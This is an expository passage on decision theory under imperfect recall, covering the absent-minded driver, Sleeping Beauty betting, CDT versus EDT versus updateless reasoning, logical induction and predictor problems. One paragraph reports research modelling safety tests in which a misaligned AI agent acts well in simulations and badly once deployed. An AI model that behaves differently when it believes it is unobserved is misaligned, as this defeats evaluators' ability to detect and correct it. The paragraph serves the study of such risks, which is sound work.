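Other writers accept that the driver should do something different at the junction. Barton Lipman described a driver who assumes that whatever plan he now picks will apply both here and at any later junction, which leads to the 4/9 plan. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, let the driver's credence vary with his choice as well. They argue that he does learn something when he sees a junction, namely that he is not already on the road to the dangerous area. On their account, continuing with probability *p* is worth

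2(4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*),

which is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. They see no inconsistency in planning on 2/3 and then using 0.53, since the driver's information has changed. They also reject the idea of holding the other junction fixed, because the same person will be reasoning there with the same resources.

This last criticism has some force, but their formula doesn't measure what the driver wants. The expression in brackets is the value of a trip as judged in the bar, and 1 + *p* is the average number of junctions he passes on a trip. He is therefore maximising his payoff *per junction*, which he can raise by passing fewer junctions. A commenter under Dai's post similarly objected that the calculation counts trips past both junctions twice, though each yields only one payoff. Judged in advance, the 0.53 plan is worth 1.28. Milano and Perea defend their method of updating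 by showing that a driver who used any other would accept a set of bets certain to lose. But those bets are settled at every junction, whereas the drive yields only one payoff, so the argument supports the driver's credence but not his plan.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that 2/3 is the best plan to make in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to it "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but say they are still confused about how the driver should reason once he is on the road. Aumann and colleagues had said that a driver could control his action at the other junction only by a kind of wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein find it equally mysterious that he should treat changing his mind at one junction as no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on. This is the dispute between CDT and EDT, applied to one person at two different times.

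### What a clock is worth

Suppose the driver has a clock and knows he will reach the first junction before midnight and the second after it. He can then plan to continue before midnight and exit afterwards, which always gets him home and is worth 4. The clock therefore adds 8/3 to the value of his best plan, or 3 if he has no die, because without either he would always end up at the motel. In general, the value of remembering more depends on how well the agent reasons without the extra memory, as *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out.

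Like the courier, the driver can choose this plan in advance and use the clock only as an input to his policy, so he needs no credence about which junction he is at. Even an unreliable clock can still help him. Suppose that at each junction a sign shows the right number with probability *r*, independently of the other sign. If he continues on "1" and exits on "2", his plan is worth *r*(4*r* + 1 − *r*) = *r*(1 + 3*r*). The plan is worth 3.33 if each sign is right 90% of the time, and 1.25 if each is right half the time and so no better than a fair coin.

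As with the labelled buttons under UDT 1.1, the extra information can't leave the driver worse off if he draws the obvious conclusions from what he observes. But a driver might recognise the first junction when he is there, yet think at the second that he could be at either, because he fails to infer from his own uncertainty that he must be at the second. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board studies variants of this kind and finds that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

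Sometimes another party has a reason to keep an agent from knowing which stage it has reached. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same mathematics to model safety tests in which an AI agent can't tell a simulation from real use. In one of their examples, an agent whose aims conflict with the tester's gets 10 for acting badly in real use and 1 for acting well there. If it acts badly in a simulation, the tester doesn't deploy it and it gets nothing. If there is always exactly one simulation, an agent that acts well with probability *g* at each stage can expect *g*(10 − 9*g*), which peaks at about 2.8 when *g* = 5/9. An agent that could tell the stages apart would act well in the simulation and badly afterwards, and get 10. With nine or more simulations, an agent that can't tell them apart from real use does best by acting well every time.

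### Stable plans can be bad

A plan that is best in advance passes the test of Aumann and colleagues, but so do some very bad plans. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the driver faces three identical junctions. Exiting at the third takes him home, which is worth 6, and every other outcome is worth nothing. Suppose he plans always to exit. Then he knows that any junction he reaches is the first. If he continues once, he will exit at the second and still get nothing. He therefore has no reason to change what he does at this junction, and the plan passes the test even though no plan is worse.

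The payoff curve shows how this can happen. Continuing with probability *p* is worth 6*p*²(1 − *p*), which peaks at 8/9 when *p* = 2/3. But the curve is flat at *p* = 0, and raising *p* from 0 to 0.01 adds only about 0.0006, because the driver has to continue twice before he gains anything. Considering a change at one turn at a time never reveals the gain from continuing twice.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare three standards that a plan might meet:

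- *Best in advance*: no other plan has a higher expected payoff before the problem begins.
- *EDT equilibrium*: the agent can't gain by changing what it does in one kind of situation, supposing that the change applies every time it is in that situation.
- *CDT equilibrium*: the agent can't gain by changing what it does on one occasion, supposing that it keeps to the plan on all other occasions, including those that look the same.

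Every plan that is best in advance is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. "Always exit" is a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium, because it pays nothing and a driver who supposes that he would roll a die at all three junctions expects more than that. If an agent faces only one kind of situation, as the driver does, its EDT equilibria are exactly the plans that are best in advance. If it faces several kinds, an EDT equilibrium may not be best in advance. In the button problem with labelled tries, pressing red twice is an equilibrium under both EDT and CDT, and it would still be one if pressing green twice paid a million dollars.

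### How hard it is to find the best plan

When an agent forgets nothing, a computer can find its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the task is NP-hard if the agent has imperfect recall, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the task remains hard even when the agent faces only one kind of situation and every course of events has at most three moves.

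The best strategy can be hard to find because of the shape of the payoff. An agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities it uses, like 4*p* − 3*p*², and an imperfect-recall problem can be built to match any polynomial. The driver's polynomial has one variable and one peak, but a polynomial in hundreds of variables can have a great many peaks, and the agent has to find the highest. CDT equilibria are easier to find because they are the points where no small change in the probabilities brings a first-order gain. A computer can look for one by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to increase the payoff until no such gain remains, and it can reach moderate precision in polynomial time. According to the 2024 paper, the same is true of EDT equilibria if there is a fixed limit on the number of actions in each situation. Without such a limit, the 2023 results rule out a fast method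 unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

The 2026 paper tested these methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes did finish on only 28% of them. It generally failed once the tree of possible events had more than about 20,000 nodes, or 100,000 in the simulation problems. Methods that look for CDT equilibria handled trees of several million nodes. The fastest were usually versions of *regret matching*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far.

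In the results the paper reports in detail, these faster methods found the best plan on every problem where the commercial solver ran long enough to identify it. But on one random problem with 42,000 nodes, the solver ran out of time with a plan worth 0.69, and none of the faster methods found one worth more than 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the faster methods settle on a plan that can be arbitrarily far below the best. An agent that chose its policy by such a method could keep a bad plan indefinitely, because changing any single decision would not improve it.

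## Can beliefs about one's own location lead to the policy that is best in advance?

An agent could work out how likely it is to be at each possible place or time and use those probabilities to choose its next act, instead of comparing whole policies from its prior. Whether this leads to the same acts as comparing policies would depends on which rule it uses for the probabilities and which decision theory it combines with that rule. Philosophers usually study this with a puzzle that is simpler than the absent-minded driver because the agent's acts don't affect how often it has to choose.

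### Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga brought the puzzle into philosophy in 2000. On Sunday, experimenters explain their plan to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings look alike to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

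Elga's answer was 1/3. If the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, because Beauty was 50% confident in heads on Sunday and has learned nothing relevant since. She always knew that she would wake at least once.

*Thirding* and *halfing* are names for general methods. A thirder weights each possible history by the number of times she would be in her present situation. A halfer rules out the histories in which she would never be in it and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If tails led to nine awakenings, the thirder's credence in heads would be 1/10 and the halfer's would still be 1/2.

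Halfers disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. Lewis held that it should rise to 2/3, while "double halfers" keep it at 1/2. Lewis's answer is awkward because the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and Beauty would then have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin nobody has yet tossed will land heads.

The two camps may be applying different standards. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks how Beauty should revise her Sunday beliefs to make her new ones as accurate as possible in expectation, given that she will forget whatever she learns on Monday. He argues that her credence should then be 1/2. But he also accepts that her evidence on waking supports 1/3, and he suggests that this conflict partly explains the long disagreement.

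### One ticket, four prices

Suppose that at each awakening the experimenters offer Beauty a ticket that costs *x* dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. On heads she can lose *x* once, and on tails she can gain 1 − *x* twice. Judged on Sunday, the policy of always buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price up to 2/3 of a dollar.

Now suppose she decides after waking, by her credences. A CDT agent considers only the ticket in front of her, since buying it has no effect on what she does on the other day. She pays up to her credence in tails, which is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer. An EDT agent takes buying now as evidence that she also buys on the other day, if there is one, so she counts the gain on tails twice. For a halfer, this gives exactly the expression above and a limit of 2/3. For a thirder, buying is worth

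⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓ × *x* = (4 − 5*x*)/3,

and she pays up to 4/5.

| Highest price Beauty will pay | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The EDT thirder counts the second awakening twice, once when she raises the probability of tails and again when she doubles the payoff. She will buy a ticket at 75 cents and lose an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. The CDT halfer doesn't count the second awakening. She turns down a ticket at 60 cents, although always buying at that price would earn her an average of 10 cents per experiment.

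In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock turned the CDT halfer's mistake into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives the figures. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 on tails. At each awakening, he sells her one that costs $10 and pays $20 on heads. A CDT halfer thinks each bet is fair, and she would want them if the terms were slightly better. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall in either case. An EDT halfer refuses the awakening bets because she sees that accepting would lose her $20 on tails and win her only $10 on heads.

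Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that two of the four combinations, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing, are safe from Dutch books of this kind. Let P(*w*) be the prior probability of a world *w*, N(*w*) the number of awakenings in it, and X(*w*) what one bet would earn there. Both agents accept the bet if

Σ P(*w*) × N(*w*) × X(*w*) > 0,

which is also the test for whether always accepting is a good policy in advance. The thirder puts N(*w*) into her probabilities, and the EDT agent puts it into her payoffs. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this result to defend halfing, arguing that Hitchcock's bets trap only halfers who follow CDT and that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem.

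### When the awakenings look different

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer shows that an EDT agent can lose money without this assumption, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. In his example, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday as before. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

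If Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely cases remain: it is Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. She should therefore be 2/3 confident that the second coin landed "opposite". Halfers and thirders agree about this, because she wakes exactly once in a white room in each case.

Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Then, whenever she wakes in a white or a black room, he offers her another bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if that coin landed "opposite". If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 however the coins land. A CDT agent refuses the later bet because its expected payout is only $22. But an EDT agent thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, since the colour gives her no reason to decide differently.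 She expects to gain $9 twice if the coin landed "opposite" and to lose $24 once if it landed "grey", so accepting seems to be worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = $4.

She goes wrong by counting what her black-room choices would earn but not everything they would lose. A bet in a black room loses money when a black Monday is followed by a grey Tuesday, and she has excluded that case because she sees white walls. The same mistake can occur without amnesia, for example if two people share a bank account, one wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones, and each takes her own choice as evidence of the other's.

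An EDT agent could avoid the problem by treating her choice in the white room as no evidence about her choice in the black room. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He concludes that the example counts strongly against EDT.

However, an agent using UDT 1.0 can also treat one choice as evidence about another, and she avoids losing on these bets because she still counts the case that the white walls rule out. If Beauty accepted in both colours of room, she would lose $24 half the time and gain $18 half the time, an average loss of $3, so she refuses. The EDT agent loses because she combines this use of evidence with updating on the colour of the room.

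### Do better winnings show that a belief is correct?

CDT with thirding does well in all these examples, which might suggest that 1/3 is the right credence. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer gives a general result that seems to support this. He calls a game *additive* if each of Beauty's actions adds its own amount to the total payoff and doesn't change what she later experiences. A CDT thirder gets the highest expected total in every additive game, while a CDT halfer fails to in some of them. The proof works because each awakening contributes to the expected total in proportion to the prior probability of the coin outcome that leads to it, and a thirder's credences within a given situation are in the same proportions.

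Outside additive games, winnings can be a bad guide to beliefs. In another of Conitzer's examples, the experimenters toss no coin and wake Beauty on three days. Each time, she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Everyone agrees that she should give each day a probability of 1/3. Suppose she is certain that she presses the same button on both of the other days. Then, whichever button that is, pressing Right today earns a CDT agent $100 more than pressing Left. She therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

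Suppose the experimenters use this game with 99% probability, and otherwise pay $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty who understands this still presses Right and expects $99. A Beauty who mistakenly swaps the two probabilities presses Left, and her actual expected payoff is $201. Her false belief therefore earns more on average than the correct one.

The problem in the three-day game is coordination, as it was with the red and green buttons. It is less severe if Beauty can randomise independently each day. Her best plan is then to press Right about 15% of the time, which is worth about $221. If she is a CDT agent and expects to follow that plan, she has no reason to depart from it. But if she expects to always press Right, she has no reason to depart from that either.

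### Whose payoffs count, and how do they add up?

Like the updateless driver, an updateless Beauty can choose without any credence about where she is. In Wei Dai's theory, the agent identifies with the algorithm that produces its decisions, not with any one moment or body in which the algorithm runs. Since there is only one algorithm, the agent doesn't need to know which instance it is. In Stuart Armstrong's similar approach, *anthropic decision theory*, identical agents treat their decisions as linked and use only the ordinary probability of the coin toss.

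Critics can object that this turns a question about probability into one about values without answering it. The limit of 2/3 came from adding Beauty's two gains on tails, which is reasonable when both go into her bank account. But suppose that on tails the experimenters make two copies of her, and each copy spends her own winnings. If we judge her policy by the total winnings, she should still pay up to 2/3. If we judge it by the average per person, always buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and the limit is 1/2. Armstrong himself pointed out that agents bet like thirders if they care about the total and like halfers if they care about the average, even though neither group assigns any probability to being a particular copy.

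The objection is harder to answer if each copy cares only about herself. A utility function over complete histories cannot express this preference, just as it cannot express the hyperbolic discounter's preference for rewards soon after *now*. Conitzer describes a Beauty who gets her reward in chocolate immediately and doesn't care about any other day. If she knew that she would wake on both days but get chocolate only on Tuesday, she would hope that it was Tuesday. The most she will stake on a bet in chocolate depends on her credence in tails, so it matters to her whether that credence should be 1/2 or 2/3. She has no best policy in advance until somebody decides how to weigh Monday's pleasure against Tuesday's.

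A defender of UDT can accept all this. Any agent that plans for several moments or copies has to weigh them somehow, and it may be clearer to do this explicitly in the utility function. But then the calculation that gave 2/3 isn't evidence against halfing, since it assumed that the payoffs should be added together.

Even one person's payoffs in one account don't always add together. If Beauty stakes a fraction of her wealth at each awakening, her gains and losses multiply. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) applies the Kelly criterion, so she maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected payoff. Her strategy is then the same whether she judges it on Sunday or on waking, and she is safe from Dutch books. If she can bet on tails at even odds, she should stake a third of her wealth each time, which leaves her with 2/3 of her starting wealth if the coin lands heads and 16/9 of it if the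 coin lands tails. A thirder who maximised the expected logarithm of her wealth at each awakening would choose the same stake.

### Why CDT and thirding fit together

The agreement between CDT with thirding and the best policy in advance extends well beyond bets. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives a proof for agents that have no memory and choose by their current observation alone, in environments that respond only to what they do. If such an agent has the policy UDT would choose and forms its beliefs by thirding, also called the self-indication assumption (SIA), CDT never gives it a reason to act differently. The converse is false, because CDT may also give a thirder no reason to abandon a worse policy.

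Tewolde and colleagues give a formula that explains both halves of this result. Suppose an agent shifts a little probability from one action to another in some kind of situation. Its expected payoff in advance then changes at a rate equal to the number of times it expects to be in that situation, multiplied by how much better the new action looks to a CDT thirder who is there. At the best policy, no small shift raises the payoff, so the CDT thirder sees nothing better to do. But the same can be true at a policy far from the best, as it was for the driver who always exits.

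The EDT equilibria use a form of double halfing, and the CDT equilibria use thirding. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, so any policy that satisfies an EDT halfer also satisfies a CDT thirder.

The discussion so far does not cover Newcomb's problem, where the payoff also depends on a prediction. Neal argues that the predictor has to simulate the agent. If so, the agent in effect acts twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, and may not know which of the two it is in.

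### Inside the predictor

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea can go. Suppose the agent facing the boxes gives a probability of one half to being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. A CDT agent therefore values taking one box at

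½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both. This assumes that the simulation cares about money that only the real agent will receive, so the question of whose payoffs count comes up here too.

With a less accurate predictor, the agent again has to choose between halfing and thirding. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time, so that one-boxing is worth $750,000 in advance and two-boxing $251,000. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box with probability one half, and on tails it simulates the agent and predicts correctly. The agent then chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as Beauty does. A halfer assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

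With the usual amounts, a CDT agent takes one box whether it is a thirder or a halfer. If the transparent box instead holds $400,000, one-boxing is still better in advance, with an expected payoff of $750,000 compared to $650,000 for two-boxing. The CDT thirder still takes one box, because a third of $1,000,000 is more than two thirds of $400,000. The CDT halfer takes both boxes, because a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three quarters of $400,000.

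Cooper and colleagues next consider cases where no simulation is in sight. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other by keeping quiet. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her forming memories, and she will face the decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she keeps quiet both times. Keeping quiet costs Dorothea 2, whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation gains her 3. The twins think alike, so if Dorothea keeps quiet with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to do so on each occasion with probability

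F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two occasions, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. As a thirder, Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one and 6/7 to being simulated.

Judged in advance, her policy is worth 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)². Three policies satisfy her as a CDT thirder.

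| Dorothea's probability of keeping quiet | Value in advance | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Neither best nor worst |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | The worst of all policies |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | The best of all policies |

The worst policy passes because the payoff curve is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum. At 0.36, Dorothea is indifferent between her two actions, so she has no reason to change. Her beliefs about where she is are compatible with the best policy, but she would need some other way to choose it over the rest.

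### Beliefs without simulations

Simulations of this kind cannot reproduce every way one person's behaviour may depend on another's, because a finite number of samples of Dorothea's actions always gives a polynomial in *p*. Cooper and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which Theodora's probability of keeping quiet is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1, and medication makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time. In this version, Dorothea's best policy in advance is to try to keep quiet every time.

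To deal with such cases, they propose a rule called *generalised generalised thirding*, which applies to anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a twin or a predictor. Ordinary thirding counts how often each of these things is expected to act. The new rule also multiplies each count by a weight for how strongly that thing's behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. It also specifies what the agent's action would amount to if the agent were that thing. For example, Dorothea may suppose that if she "is" Theodora, her decision to keep quiet only makes Theodora somewhat more likely to keep quiet.

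With one permissible set of weights, Dorothea assigns probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora on one of Theodora's two occasions. Suppose she expects to keep quiet every time. If she is herself, keeping quiet now lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, it raises by 0.2 the chance that both of Theodora's choices are cooperative, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from keeping quiet is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so a CDT agent with these beliefs keeps quiet.

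The main theorem is that this always works if the dependence is differentiable. A CDT agent that uses the rule can endorse a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the policy's value in advance. The policies that are best in advance always meet this condition, but the paper's example shows that the worst policy can meet it too.

It is less clear that the probabilities in the theorem are *beliefs* about one's location. In the same case, another method from the paper, which models only the effects of small changes in policy, gives Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself. Both methods endorse the same policies. Many other probabilities would also work, because one can always add a simulation whose result the predictor ignores. The agent also doesn't have to resemble the thing it might be. Cooper and colleagues note that if twins wear shoes of different colours,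 CDT may fail to support the best policy unless each twin allows that she might be the one in the other shoes, which would be hard to believe for someone who can see her own feet. The probabilities aren't entirely arbitrary, since they can't depend on what the agent wants, but they look more like a bookkeeping device than beliefs about where the agent is.

The method also fails in some cases whatever numbers are chosen. Suppose a predictor leaves an agent a bottle of wine, and has poisoned it if the agent's policy gives *any* positive probability to drinking. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy can reason that if it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking it gains 1. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink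 anyway. A CDT agent therefore drinks, provided it gives some probability to being the real agent and none to situations that its own policy makes impossible.

The predictor's response here jumps as soon as the probability of drinking rises above zero, so no small change in policy has a small effect. An updateless agent compares the policies directly instead of relying on small changes. Never drinking is worth 0 and drinking with probability *p* is worth −100*p*, so the agent chooses never to drink.

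## What does it mean to be early or late in logical time?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, it has to finish the agent's calculation before it can make its prediction. The prediction then comes before the choice in clock time but after it in the order of calculation, which Demski calls logical time in *Logical Time*. A decision is later in logical time than the calculations it depends on, regardless of when each happens in clock time.

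His example is a chess player who considers moving her bishop. She plays the game out in her head, sees that she would lose within a few moves, and moves a different piece. The lost game never takes place on the board, but it is earlier in logical time than her real move, because that move depends on how the imagined game ended.

A predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone. The driver in the desert judges the traveller by his face, and she can do this because he reasons much as other people do. In Demski's account, a fact about how facial expressions relate to behaviour connects her prediction to his choice, and this fact comes much earlier in logical time than their meeting.

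### Prices for mathematical sentences

An agent early in logical time has to act before it has finished some calculations, so it needs a way to assign probabilities to their results. Standard probability theory can't provide one because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth from the outset.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes an alternative, the logical inductor, which treats probabilities as market prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on day *n* means the inductor gives the sentence a probability of 50% on that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders buy and sell at the market's prices, using any strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast (in time polynomial in *n*). The market is a logical inductor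 if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

This condition forces prices to reflect patterns before anyone has proved them. Suppose that a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes far longer than the last. If the market kept offering the sentence "run *n* prints 0, 1 or 2" for 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, make 10 cents and start again, forever. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* must therefore approach $1, even if the run won't finish for centuries. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the later ones. Where no fast trader could find a pattern, prices settle on frequencies. For example, if late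 digits of π are hard to predict, "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" ends up costing about 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day it combines the trades of a growing list of budgeted traders and searches for prices at which the combination can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combination can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. No single trader can make unlimited profits, because the combination would then make unlimited profits too.

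The guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the market would still count as a logical inductor. Early prices can also contradict one another. On day 17, for example, the market might give "A and B" a probability of 12% and B alone a probability of 1%. No program can calculate how long each theorem's price will take to get near $1 and stay there, because such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible in general.

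A logical inductor comes to treat its later prices as better informed. Its present price for a sentence is close to the price it expects to set after more computation, so it doesn't expect further computation to push its beliefs in any particular direction. It is less clear what a logical inductor believes about the consequences of a sentence it has already found to be false. An updateless agent may need such beliefs, since it has to consider what would have followed if a calculation had come out differently.

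### Longer proofs and stronger axioms

In Demski's simpler model of logical time, a theorem prover works through all proofs in order of length, and a fact's position is the point at which the prover reaches its proof. A reasoner who has searched longer proofs is later than one who has searched only short ones.

The model becomes more complicated when two reasoners start from different axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC is the standard set for set theory. ZFC is stronger. It can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true, which PA can't prove about itself. A reasoner with ZFC may therefore have a short proof of something that a reasoner with PA could establish only by a very long calculation. If the PA reasoner has time for that calculation, it is ahead in the length of its proofs but behind in the strength of its axioms.

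Logical induction merges these two dimensions into one, running time, because running for longer has much the same effect as adding axioms. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that starts from PA will eventually assign a high probability to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to any given length. More generally, Demski writes, it learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove.

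A logical inductor that has run for a short time can still predict an agent that thinks for much longer, if the agent's decisions settle into a pattern. But the only way to be certain of a calculation's result is to carry it out. A predictor that stops earlier than the agent must accept some chance of error, because the agent's extra thinking might change its decision. Stronger axioms give a predictor shorter proofs but don't remove this risk, because adding axioms to a consistent system can make it inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything.

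### Agent simulates predictor

Extra computing power can make an agent worse off. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate what the predictor will do. Taking both boxes then gets the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. The agent therefore takes both in either case, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty.

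Vladimir Slepnev turned the problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", into a formal model. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two versions. In the first, the agent uses PA and can search very long proofs. It looks for a proof that one of its actions earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor uses ZFC but searches only proofs up to a fixed length. It fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box.

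If the predictor fills the box, the agent can retrace the predictor's whole search in PA and prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. It looks for a proof of this first, so it takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that too. It finds no proof that any action earns $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, then finds a proof that taking both boxes earns $1,000, and again takes both. There is a short proof in ZFC that the agent will take both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

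In the second version, the agent and the predictor swap axioms and search lengths. The agent now uses ZFC but can search only proofs too short to retrace the predictor's search. However, ZFC has a short proof that the agent will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. The agent can therefore show that taking one box earns $1,000,000. It can't show that anything earns $1,001,000, so it takes one box. The predictor retraces the agent's limited search in PA, finds that the agent takes one box, and fills the box.

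| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, long proofs | ZFC, limited proofs | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| ZFC, limited proofs | PA, long proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |

The first agent's two-boxing may be reasonable. As a commenter points out, PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as the agent can tell, the predictor might "prove" something false about it and make a prediction that doesn't match its choice. But the same commenter finds it worrying that the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get nothing". From outside the problem, we can see that this proof is valid only because the agent isn't going to take one box, and that an agent that reliably took one box would have found the million there.

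The problem doesn't depend on axioms, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) restates it for logical inductors. Suppose the agent can run a logical inductor for a million days of trading, but the predictor can run it for only a thousand. The predictor fills the box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box. An agent that decides on the last day can look back at the prices from day 1,000, work out whether the box is full, and take both boxes regardless. Once the market has learned this pattern, the predictor expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

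Now suppose that the agent fixes its rule on day 100. It doesn't yet know the prediction, and the market's prices can still reflect the connection between the rule it adopts and the contents of the box. "Take one box, whatever I calculate later" therefore looks like the best simple rule. The predictor can reproduce the first hundred days, so it sees which rule the agent chose and fills the box. The agent may still work out the prediction before it acts, but it no longer uses the result to choose between rules. (Demski calls this method policy selection.)

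The agent could do slightly better against this predictor by taking one box with probability just over 95%. The box would still be full, and the agent would get the extra $1,000 nearly one time in twenty, which is worth almost $50 on average. If the predictor instead put in $10,000 for each percentage point of confidence, the agent should always take one box, since each percentage point of two-boxing would cost it $10,000 and gain it $10.

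The million-day agent loses because it chooses too late in logical time for the predictor to take account of any decision to leave the $1,000 behind. A commenter under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* concludes more generally that an agent should commit to a policy early in logical time when this raises its expected utility, so that even predictors with little computing power can know it will carry the policy out.

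### Single games as repeated games

A market can learn how an agent will decide only if it has similar decisions to learn from. Demski argues that similar decisions are always available, because an agent can examine smaller versions of its problem, including the same problem with less time to think. These versions come earlier in logical time than the real decision, like earlier rounds of a game, so he concludes that "in logical time, all games are iterated games".

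Logical time matters most for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns $1 more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory recommends it in a single game. If the players meet repeatedly, they can do better with tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Demski suggests that players who understand logical time can use tit-for-tat in a single game, by copying what the other player does in versions of the game where both have thought less.

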